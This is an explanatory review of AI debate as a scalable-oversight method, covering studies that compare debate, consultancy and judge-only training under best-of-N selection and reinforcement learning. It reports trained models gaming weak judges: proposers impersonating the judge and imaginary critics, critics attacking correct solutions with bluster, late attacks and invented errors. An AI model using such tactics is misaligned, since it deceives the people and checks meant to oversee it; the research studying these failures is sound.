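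Results were mixed for other model judges. GPT-5.2 improved after debates, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues tested consultancy only with Claude Sonnet 4, so these results don't show whether debate helped the other judges more than a consultant would have.

Carro and colleagues' tentative explanation is that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. A judge of similar ability has little to learn, and a very weak one can't follow the arguments. Human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they were probably further behind the debaters than most of the model judges were and still benefited. They may be better at using a debate than models that have mostly learned to answer questions directly.

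Neither of the 2026 studies trained its debaters, so they show how a ranking depends on the judge at one level of pressure.

### What happened as the pressure rose

Only some of these studies varied the strength of the debaters:

| Study | Change in the debaters or consultants | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | From GPT-4 to skilled people | Up from 78% to 84% | Down from 80% to 74% |
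| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning and selection | No strong trend | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | Stronger models and more selection | Up | Down |
| Kenton and colleagues | Stronger models and more selection | Slightly up with hidden texts, no clear trend otherwise | Not tested |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Self-play for debaters, solo practice for consultants | Up by four points | No trend |

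In all three studies that tested both protocols, debate's lead over consultancy grew as the pressure to win increased. Michael and colleagues' result could be chance, and a credulous judge inflated Khan and colleagues' result, but Arnesen and colleagues also found that the lead grew, using a corrected judge and debaters that were actually trained. These results are a good counterexample to the idea that protocol rankings generally reverse when debaters try harder to win.

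The pressure to win was still modest, since Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model for two rounds and Khan and colleagues only selected among arguments. All three studies also used stories with quotations that the judge could trust, which is close to ideal for an honest debater.

The ranking of debate against consultancy should be more likely to hold than a ranking of two forms of debate. A dishonest consultant can use almost any trick that a dishonest debater can, including an obfuscated argument, and has no opponent to point out that something is wrong. Pressure that damages debate should therefore usually damage consultancy too. But two forms of debate can differ in the rule that stops a particular trick, in which case they will look equally good until debaters discover the trick and one form starts to look much worse.

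Differences between forms of debate also tend to be small. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debaters who spoke at the same time and debaters who took turns. Elasky and colleagues found that adding rebuttals made no difference, and Arnesen and colleagues found the same for adding a second turn. If two protocols start out equal, even a small effect of training decides which ranks higher. Reversing debate's lead of nine or ten points over consultancy would take a larger effect.

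Debate allows some tricks that consultancy doesn't. In a few of Michael and colleagues' debates, the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. If training made false accusations much more effective, judges could reject correct answers that they would have accepted from a single adviser.

Assigning answers also handicaps consultancy more as optimization pressure increases, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and becomes better at misleading the judge. Debate's growing lead over this form of consultancy is therefore weak evidence that debate would stay ahead of an adviser that chooses its own answer, or of judge-only training.

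## Varying the pressure on debaters with best-of-N selection

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment compared debate with judge-only training at several levels of pressure, without training any model. They had debaters write many arguments, then calculated how often the proposer would be right if each side picked its best from a growing number of attempts.

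The group has eight members and works closely with alignment researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Arcadia Impact's *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*. It worries that on questions that are hard to check, training will make models persuasive faster than it makes them accurate. Earlier debate studies also used best-of-N, but they picked each argument without working out the opponent's best reply, and they measured the judge's accuracy instead of the proposer's.

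### A tree of solutions and critiques

Arcadia Alignment compared three protocols: the judge alone, as in judge-only training; the judge with a critic; and the judge with a critic and a rebuttal by the proposer.

With a critic, the procedure works like this:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge reads every solution with every critique and says whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability that the judge model gives to "yes", divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no".
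3. A program weights the 50 critiques of each solution as if the critic had drawn m of them at random and kept the one with the lowest score. The weighted average score becomes the solution's value.
4. The program weights the 50 solutions as if the proposer had drawn n of them and kept the one with the highest value.
5. Proposer accuracy is the total weight on correct solutions.

The rebuttal protocol adds 20 rebuttals to each critique and one more round of selection, in which the proposer favours the highest-scoring rebuttals.

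For one wrong solution to a coding problem, a weak critique left the judge's score at 0.59 and a strong one lowered it to zero. If these were the only two critiques and were equally likely, the solution's value would be about 0.30 at m = 1. At m = 2, the critic keeps the strong critique unless it draws the weak one twice, so the value falls to about 0.15.

The debaters write everything before any selection takes place, so the experimenter can change n and m without generating new text, or put pressure on only one player.

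### The selection formula

Suppose a pool holds N solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest value to N for the highest. If the proposer draws n times with replacement and keeps the best, it ends up with the solution of rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that every draw has rank r or lower, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below r. Their difference is the probability that the best draw has rank exactly r. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for any model with finitely many possible outputs and no tied scores.

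With N = 50 and n = 10, the probability of choosing the top solution is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% without selection. The probability of choosing one of the top five is 65%, and the probability of choosing one of the bottom 25 is about 0.1%. Raising n to 20 increases the top solution's probability to 33%.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects accuracy. Of 50 solutions, 20 are correct. The judge ranks three wrong solutions first, then the 20 correct ones, then the other 27 wrong ones. A critic then shows that the top three are wrong, and the judge moves them to the bottom.

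| n | Accuracy with the judge alone | Accuracy with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 59% | 64% |
| 4 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 54% | 99% |
| 20 | 29% | Almost 100% |

With the judge alone, accuracy rises at first because selection weeds out the obviously bad solutions, then falls because the three impostors are selected more and more often. The judge's average score rises throughout. Someone who stopped at n = 4 would think that selecting against this judge worked well.

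### Models and questions

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters with reasoning off. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model that answered in a single word. Arcadia Alignment also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B as judges.

The 28 questions came from three sets. LiveCodeBench, which supplied ten of them, contains competitive programming problems. ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The miniF2F set contains theorems to prove in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Programs can mark the answers in all three sets, so the researchers knew which solutions were correct, but the judge had to decide by reading.

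The researchers kept only questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, so accuracy could rise or fall. They then repeated the comparison on 30 questions drawn at random from those Sonnet solved sometimes but not always. The general pattern was the same, though rebuttals helped more on the grid puzzles.

With rebuttals, each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model. That cost about $500 with Sonnet 4.6, plus $3 for the judge, so 28 questions would cost roughly $14,000. Reinforcement learning on a model of this size would cost far more, and outsiders can't train Sonnet's weights anyway. But the number of calls multiplies with every turn. With a critic but no rebuttals, a question takes 2,550 calls, while adding 20 replies to each rebuttal would take a million more.

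### Adding a critic and a rebuttal

On the coding problems, selecting harder against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This judge hacking appeared with no more than 20 draws per question. On the grid puzzles, selection with the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge can still be useful when its errors don't coincide with the model's wrong answers.

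Adding a critic removed the effect on the coding problems. The win rate fell, and accuracy now rose with selection. The critic also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. When the proposer chose the best of ten, accuracy averaged over three judges was generally higher with a critic than without one.

The rebuttal raised accuracy further on the coding problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the proposer's win rate rose even more. The prompts suggest a possible reason, which Arcadia Alignment did not test. In a coding debate, the proposer has to trace its program on the critic's input, and a judge can follow the steps. In a Lean debate, the proposer may have to insist that a lemma exists or that a command finishes the proof. A judge that can't run Lean has little way to check such claims, and the proposer, which isn't allowed to concede, speaks last.

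Another experiment tested whether debate helped only because it used more text. Sonnet wrote new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal, and these went through best-of-N selection against the judge alone. Longer thinking raised accuracy on all three problem sets, but selection still led to judge hacking on two of them. Debate did better than longer thinking on the coding problems and grid puzzles, and worse on the Lean proofs.

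Letting the judge reason before answering made little difference on the coding problems, except that it made the judge more accurate when working alone. Some of the critic's advantage in the main experiment may therefore come from limiting the judge's reasoning. Critiques and rebuttals from a stronger model still helped more than extra reasoning by the weak judge.

### Whether the order changed

At n = 1, the three main protocols have identical proposer accuracy, because without selection every solution in the pool has the same weight whatever the judge thinks of it. There is therefore no initial order for selection to reverse, and differences appear only once the proposer starts to select. Comparing these protocols on proposer accuracy without applying pressure can't show which is better.

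The protocols' ranking could still flip between, say, n = 2 and n = 20, but Arcadia Alignment describes no such flip. On the coding problems, the gap between the judge alone and the judge with a critic widens as n grows. The rebuttal's effect changes sign between coding problems and Lean proofs, but the task causes that change, not the pressure on the debaters.

The control with longer thinking looks more like a reversal. It used a different pool of solutions with higher accuracy, so it presumably started ahead of the debate protocols, which used the original pool. By n = 10 it had fallen behind them on two of the three sets, the coding problems and grid puzzles. A developer who compared the two options without selection would have used the computing budget for longer thinking, which was the wrong choice for those two sets. The options also differ in how the proposer writes, so the reversal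 may not be due to the protocol alone. It also runs opposite to the worry about debate, since pressure favoured the protocol with an opponent.

The results are less settled at the highest levels of pressure, where some accuracy curves with a critic were starting to bend downwards. Arcadia Alignment reads this as a possible early sign that the proposer was learning to beat the critic and judge together. If the curves kept falling, more pressure could shrink or remove debate's lead.

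### Selecting stronger critiques

Using the best of ten critiques instead of an unselected one made almost no difference to proposer accuracy in any of the three sets. The same was true of rebuttals. If this held in general, a developer could train the proposer against a fixed, prompted critic instead of training both players. That would fit with the low-compute design of one answer, one critique and a verdict, which Elasky and colleagues recommend when there is no training.

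There are good reasons to doubt that the result would last. On some tasks, selection with a critic already brought accuracy close to its ceiling, so a better critic could add little. A small n also lowers the ceiling. A proposer that is right 40% of the time reaches only 64% at n = 2 even with a perfect judge, because both draws are wrong 36% of the time. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to get past the ordinary one, which would require harder questions or much more selection.

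The measurements also become noisier as the critic selects harder. At m = 10, most of the weight falls on a few critiques, and the estimate is about as precise as a plain average of nine or ten critiques. On the coding problems with rebuttals, critic selection seemed to help slightly when the proposer was selecting hard, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the effect was real.

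The critics were also at a disadvantage because they ran with reasoning turned off. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had grown suspicious.

Critic selection helped on five of the ten coding problems, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to stronger critics finding an input that makes the program fail. It did harm on another problem, because even in the best critique, the critic could point to a suspicious step in the program but not to an input that broke it.

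The successful critique in the published example relies on a wrong calculation. The incorrect solution it attacks uses a formula for the average length of a random walk that has to visit every point of a star-shaped tree. The weak and strong critiques both test the formula on a tree with a centre and two leaves, where it gives 6. The weak critique calculates 6 as well and accepts the formula, while the strong one calculates 4 and concludes that the formula is wrong. The correct answer is 5: one step to the first leaf, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other leaf. The strong critique won because its mistake happened to disagree with the formula. A similar mistake could have discredited a correct solution, so selecting critiques by the judge's score does not separate sound calculations from lucky ones.

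A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post suggests that much of the critic's benefit comes from averaging. Even at m = 1, a solution's value is its mean score over 50 different critiques, whereas the judge alone scores it once. Averaging had a large effect, and favouring the most damaging critiques had a minimal one, except on the coding problems with rebuttals. Best-of-N selects the solution with the highest score, so it tends to pick solutions that the judge overrated by chance. Training may gain less from averaging because it spreads its updates over many attempts, which already smooths out some of those errors.

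Training runs have also produced contrary evidence. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that debate with a frozen critic did no better than judge-only training, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

### How far selection resembles training

The case for using best-of-N in place of training rests partly on theory. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for drifting from its original version, and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N comes close to the optimal solution under such a penalty. The result is asymptotic and assumes that the number of samples grows exponentially with the length of the output. Ten or twenty samples correspond to light training at most.

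Beirami and colleagues show that selection can move a model away from the original by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that other researchers had often treated as exact. This limit is 1.4 at n = 10 and 2.0 at n = 20. It grows so slowly that it is only about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

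Gao and his co-authors provide the main experimental support. They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score rose and then fell. The two curves looked similar when plotted against the score being optimized, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak.

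Arcadia Alignment therefore expects the slope of its curves to carry over to training better than their height. It also points out that the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 percentage points, far more than a single training step would achieve. This reasonably answers the complaint that choosing among ten samples is too weak to show anything. But Gao and colleagues had one model optimizing against a fixed scorer, with no opponent, and Arcadia Alignment grants that the correspondence between selection and training is less straightforward with two players. Even if the curves are similar, selection and training may find different exploits.

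Best-of-N only selects from what the model already writes, so it can make an output at most n times as likely as before. Suppose a phrase fools the judge on every question, but the model uses it once in a thousand attempts. A pool of 50 solutions would contain the phrase for only about 5% of questions, and at n = 10 the proposer would use it about 1% of the time, which is too rarely to visibly change average accuracy.

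Each training step starts from the model produced by the previous one. If a model learned to imitate its own best-of-ten outputs perfectly, and the phrase always won, the phrase's frequency would rise from 0.1% to 1.0%, then 9.5%, then 63%, and above 99.9% after the fourth round. Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, while best-of-N starts afresh each time. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation and expects that training might favour such universal tricks.

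So a failure under best-of-N is stronger evidence than a success. If ten or twenty draws lower accuracy, as they did on the coding problems with the judge alone, the judge has errors that training could easily find. If accuracy holds up, the exploit may just be too rare to appear in a pool of 50. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer against a judge alone, it began to insert comments impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution.

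## Training runs by Wells and colleagues: better answers, worse verdicts

In July 2026, Wells, Velja and colleagues published an update on experiments in which they trained both debaters with reinforcement learning and let the proposer choose its own answer. During training, the proposer's answers improved, but the judge's verdicts got much worse in the longer of the two debate formats.

The project began at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Lennie Wells and Joan Velja gave a talk there on building an empirical science of debate. They hope developers will use debate to train AI systems that do alignment research, where dishonest work could affect every later generation of models.

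### Four ways to train the same model

The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model. They worked on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of mathematics competition questions. Only the debaters were trained. In one set of runs, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In another, it was the Qwen model the debaters started from.

Wells and colleagues compared four training conditions. They call the first one consultancy, but it is judge-only training, and the proposer never has to defend an assigned answer.

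| Condition | Text produced | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-only training | Solution | Judge's verdict |
| Short debate | Solution, critique | Judge's verdict |
| Long debate | Solution, critique, proposer's rebuttal, critic's final response | Judge's verdict |
| Training on true answers | Solution | Whether the answer is correct |

Each debater could also reason privately before its first turn. Every piece of text, including this reasoning, had a limit of 768 tokens (words or parts of words).

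Each training step ran eight debates on each of 64 questions, for a total of 512. The training program compared each proposer's reward with the average for the eight proposers on the same question, and did the same for the critics. A step of the long debate cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250. Running four conditions three times each would have cost around $3,000.

The researchers expected proposer accuracy to be highest with training on true answers and lowest with judge-only training, because a weak judge would give a noisy reward and the proposer might learn to exploit its biases. If debate worked, accuracy with debate training would fall in between.

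### Better answers

With the weak judge, the results matched this prediction. Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in all four conditions, and both debate formats ended up between the floor and the ceiling.

With the strong judge, accuracy also rose in every condition, but the curves were too close to rank. This judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic could add little.

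Neither result is a rank reversal, because all the runs started from the same model. There was no meaningful order in proposer accuracy to reverse, as with Arcadia Alignment's protocols before selection.

### Worse verdicts

In the long debate, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The strong judge also began to reject correct solutions, but more gradually and less often.

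The critic had learned to attack every solution, right or wrong, and the weak judge usually sided with the critic. The critic repeatedly called solutions incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotive language without identifying a real mistake. In the long debate, it also learned to agree with the proposer in its first critique and then declare the solution wrong in its final turn.

The long debate looks better or worse depending on the measure. With the weak judge, it produced better answers than judge-only training, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate. That decline doesn't show a reversal in rank either, because Wells and colleagues describe accuracy falling within one protocol, not two protocols swapping ranks.

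An experiment without training would not have shown either result. Before training, proposer accuracy had not yet diverged. The verdicts were at their best then because the researchers had adjusted the prompts until the judge's rewards closely tracked correctness.

### Learning from a judge that rejects correct answers

A proposer can improve even when the judge rejects most of its correct solutions, because this kind of training depends on which of the eight solutions to a question do better than the others. If a harsh critic lowers every solution's chance of winning by the same amount, the average falls too, and the comparison between solutions stays the same.

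In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) mathematically model training with an unreliable grader. They define J as the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, correct answers become more common when J is above zero and less common when it is below zero. Grader errors that leave J above zero slow learning but don't change where it ends up. When they trained a small language model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J, as their mathematical model predicts.

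Their account fits these runs, although they don't discuss debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluster, the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If the proposer is right 80% of the time, judge accuracy drops from 86% to 35%, which is worse than tossing a coin. J drops from 0.6 to 0.15, so the reward still favours correct answers, but only a quarter as strongly.

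This protection has limits. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 1% of solutions, all eight solutions will lose on about 92% of questions, and the proposer will learn nothing from those questions. J also doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong answers, so if the judge accepts one kind more often than correct answers, training can make that kind more common even while J is above zero.

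That is probably why the critic's judge hacking harmed the answers less than a proposer's judge hacking can. The critic attacked correct and wrong solutions alike. But when a proposer learns a trick that wins with wrong answers, as happened when Kenton and colleagues trained one against a judge alone, training rewards it for giving those answers.

On tasks without known answers, a developer would find this situation hard to recognise, because they would see the proposer's win rate fall but couldn't measure the rise in its accuracy. Wells and colleagues suggest that regular checks on a few questions with known answers would reveal the judge's decline. They also point out that a developer who only wants good solutions might accept bad verdicts, since the trained model would usually answer without a debate.

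But self-play would be a poor choice for a developer who wants an honest research assistant, because it also teaches the same model to make false accusations.

### The critic's incentives and the last word

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules. The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is correct, so it never gains by honestly agreeing. The critic also speaks last in both debate formats. In the long debate, a critic that agrees at first and attacks at the end gives the proposer nothing to rebut until it is too late to reply.

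*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), an essay prompted by the MATS talk, describes how competitive policy debate in the United States addresses the same advantage. Speakers can't introduce new arguments in their final speeches, and the side defending the proposal speaks last.

In the comments, Elasky, a former competitive debater, suggests a similar rule for AI systems. A debater could introduce an argument after its first speech only in response to something new. This would rule out the critic's late attack if the judge enforced it, but a judge that gives in to forceful language might not.

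Wells and colleagues suggest having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. Elasky favours simultaneous speeches too, but notes that both sides could still save their best arguments for the end. Another option is the 2020 rule from Barnes and Christiano that lets a debater give up some reward to continue the debate, which the proposer could use to answer a late attack.

Kenton and colleagues tried giving the proposer the last word, using a judge they had deliberately weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The final rebuttal seems to have helped, since verdicts stayed more accurate during training than they did without it, and the proposer's answers improved. But the proposer also learned to write its rebuttals in bold and capital letters and to make accusations against the critic.

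The critic's incentives are harder to fix. Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty when the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded. But someone has to decide whether the proposer has shown this, and if the weak judge decides, the critic can try to fool it again. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than judge-only training, even though draws might be expected to reduce the penalty for honest agreement. The same team had more success when it limited the length of critiques.

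Wells and colleagues expect other models and tasks to produce similar behaviour under these rules. They don't know whether a few changes would make the protocol robust or whether each change would just expose another weakness. OpenAI's team faced the same question in 2019, when people had to think of the dishonest tactics themselves. The debaters that Wells and colleagues trained learned such tactics through reinforcement learning within a short training run.

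Human debating gives some reason to be pessimistic about patching. According to the essay, many policy debaters now speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. Elasky says that the formats under the most competitive pressure have kept few rules beyond the two sides, the speaking times and a topic that debaters often ignore.

### Starting conditions and rules

Wells and colleagues distinguish between the starting conditions of a debate and its rules. The starting conditions are the debaters' initial weights and the prompts that tell them how to behave. The rules include the order of turns, what each debater can see and how the judge decides who wins. They think the rules determine which outcomes training can reach, while the starting conditions affect which of those it does reach. They expect the effect of the starting conditions to fade with enough training,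 though they present this as a loose framework and not a theorem.

Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for this. They prompted the critic either to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, or to make the strongest possible case against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way with either prompt, looking for faults and picking at ambiguities in the question. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Wells and colleagues also instructed their debaters to seek the truth, but the critic still learned to mislead the judge.

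If Wells and colleagues are right, comparisons between untrained debaters may reflect differences in prompts more than differences in protocols. A model that has learned to be helpful may criticize fairly by default, even when the rules reward unfair criticism. David Africa, another commenter on the essay, says AI debaters tend to be too eager to agree. A protocol that depends on this habit will look better before debaters are trained to win than after.

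Starting conditions can still matter when training is short or could lead to several stable outcomes. Wells and colleagues think these conditions may be particularly important in small experiments, which would include their own.

Wells and colleagues also considered how much they could learn about training from experiments that take less compute. Checking whether correct solutions earn more reward in debates between untrained models shows only the direction in which training will push at first. Best-of-N shows the effects of further optimization, though not as much as training applies. They also let debaters learn from earlier debates in their prompts, without changing their weights. The debaters began to reason openly about how to persuade the judge, but their tactics seemed different from those that reinforcement learning would find.

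### How much the runs can support

The published curves come from a single random seed, so a different run could put the protocols in another order. Wells and colleagues say their other experiments were consistent with these results, but they had not yet done a larger analysis. They had also hoped for a positive result and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for judge-only training. They did little to improve the Llama judge's prompt and had no run in which a trained proposer faced a fixed critic. For these reasons, they decline to claim that any method is better than another.

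Another problem, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by shortening its reasoning. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to fit a solution into 768 tokens. This could also help explain why accuracy rose even when a weak judge provided the only reward.

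Debate's lead over judge-only training is therefore weak evidence about which protocol is better. The finding about the critic's behaviour is more convincing because the behaviour appeared with both judges and follows directly from what the rules reward. Kenton and colleagues saw similar behaviour with a different model and harder problems. Before they limited critique length, their critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every question.

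## Google DeepMind's training runs: debate against direct reward from a judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published training runs with more capable models and harder problems than the July runs on MATH. Training the proposer on direct reward from a judge raised its accuracy for a while and then lowered it. Debate training reached a slightly higher accuracy and maintained it, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

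### A stronger model and a frozen judge

The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and the other half, the validation set, only to measure results.

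When the judge solved the validation problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The setup was meant to imitate a developer using last year's model to supervise the training of this year's.

Kenton and colleagues compared judge-only training with two forms of debate, one with a critique and one with a critique and a rebuttal. They also trained a proposer on true answers to set an upper bound on performance. The debaters could reason privately at any length, but critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. Debaters lost reward for exceeding the limit.

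One model learned both roles. For each problem, the training program picked a turn at random and generated the earlier turns once. It then sampled several versions of the chosen turn, continued the debate from each version to a verdict, and updated the model on the chosen turn alone. In debates without a rebuttal, about half of each batch therefore trained the model to write solutions and half trained it to write critiques.

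### Scoring the verdicts

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely verdicts track the truth. Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts, and TN the wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1. The invented judges below each assess 100 solutions, of which 75 are correct.

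| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 0.54 |
| Accepts almost everything | 74 | 1 | 22 | 3 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 65% | 0 |
| Rejects almost everything | 15 | 60 | 1 | 24 | 39% | 0.19 |

The second judge has almost stopped catching mistakes, yet its accuracy is only three points below the first judge's, while its MCC is less than half the first judge's. MCC also falls when a critic pressures the judge into rejecting correct work, as in the last row, so it can reveal hacking by either debater.

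Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking, but MCC can also fall for other reasons. It depends partly on the share of solutions that are correct. A judge that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones scores 0.60 when half the solutions are correct and 0.54 when three-quarters are. The wrong solutions that remain after training may also be harder to spot. A large drop in MCC together with falling proposer accuracy is much harder to explain without judge hacking, and judge-only training produced both.

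### How judge-only training went wrong

Under judge-only training, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The judge's MCC fell steadily. By 30% of the way through training, the proposer was impersonating the judge in about 90% of solutions. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. Her boss adds nine letters to the pile in numerical order during the day, and by lunchtime she has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 was still to be typed and would always come first. But if k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 positions or may already have been typed. This gives k + 2 possible orders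 for each set of remaining letters, and 704 in total.

After giving its argument, the proposer added comments from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic. It called the problem an "Easy win". The real judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

With debate, the reward rose less and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared problems flawed, but it did not impersonate the judge. Kenton and colleagues cannot fully explain which tricks debate prevents. One likely reason it prevents some is that an imaginary critic who finds no fault is less convincing when a real critic speaks next.

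The critic also found real mistakes. In one debate, the proposer had to find the minimum value of an expression and answered about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that the answer relied on a cubic equation having three positive solutions when it had only one real solution. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. A wrong answer so close to the right one would be easy for a weak judge to miss.

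### Peak accuracy

| Training | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate with a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The judge-only peak was 2.1 points below debate's peak and 4.7 points below the peak with true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% (2.1/4.7) of the gap between a weak judge and a perfect one.

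That percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with true answers. Debate would have closed 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the probability at about 93% if the answers carried only a quarter as much information as independent ones would. The estimate also does not account for how much results might vary if the researchers repeated the training.

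Google DeepMind's method may also slightly favour debate. It uses the true answers to find the best stretch of each run, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a little too high. A run with a long plateau has more chances of a lucky measurement than one with a brief peak.

But a developer without true answers couldn't find the peak and would have to guess when to stop. With judge-only training, they could easily train for too long. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider debate's stability more important than its two-point lead, and they are probably right. The stability is also less likely than the lead to be a statistical accident, since it lasted for more than half of training.

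### What an early stop would have shown

Proposer accuracy started at the same level under both methods, as in the July runs, but then rose more slowly under debate. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut debate's learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of the judge-only rate. Debate also used only half of each batch to train solutions.

The accuracy curves very probably cross, although Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this, because judge-only training improved faster and peaked earlier but debate finished ahead. A developer who stopped both runs near the judge-only peak would probably have concluded that the critic was a waste of computing power.

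If training steps are the measure of optimization pressure, this would be a rank reversal in debate's favour. It would be weak evidence about the protocols, though, because the difference in learning rates could produce it. A fairer comparison would match the runs by how far each proposer had moved from the original model.

The learning rate also raises a more serious doubt about the main result. A model that changes slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so debate might have looked stable partly because it was trained with a lower learning rate.

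There is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers paired proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after that, so debate training seems to have stabilized, at a higher accuracy than judge-only training ever reached. The test also showed no clear sign of the cycles that the original debate proposal warned about.

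However, a lower learning rate alone can sometimes produce a higher and more stable peak. A judge-only run at the lower rate would show how much of the benefit came from the critic, but Kenton and colleagues report no such run.

### Starting with a dishonest prompt

In another experiment, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong but convincing answers. Its accuracy was much lower at first, and it sometimes mentioned in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Training with either judge-only reward or debate raised its accuracy to about the same peak as that of a proposer with the ordinary prompt. Solving the problem correctly was apparently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. A test of the untrained model would have shown the effect of the prompt but not this recovery.

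The critic's prompt had a more lasting effect. When the judge was weaker and the critic was told to mislead it, the critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training. The verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, although the proposer's accuracy rose about as much. Dishonesty lowered the proposer's reward, so training removed it, but the critic's false accusations won debates.

The proposer's recovery is only mild evidence that debate can correct a dishonest model. Kenton and colleagues point out that a model that learned to deceive during earlier training could be much harder to correct than one that was following a prompt.

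### The word limit

In these experiments, the comparison between critics with and without a word limit comes closest to a rank reversal within debate. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's attacks kept getting longer and won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues say in their blog post about the work that accuracy collapsed. Accuracy did not collapse with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and peak accuracy was similar at all three limits.

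Before training, one could reasonably expect judges to do better with critiques of unlimited length than with short ones. A critic with unlimited space can explain a subtle error in full, and one with little to say can stop early. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, so extra space should have done little harm. If judges did at least as well with long critiques as with short ones when the critics were untrained, then training reversed the ranking.

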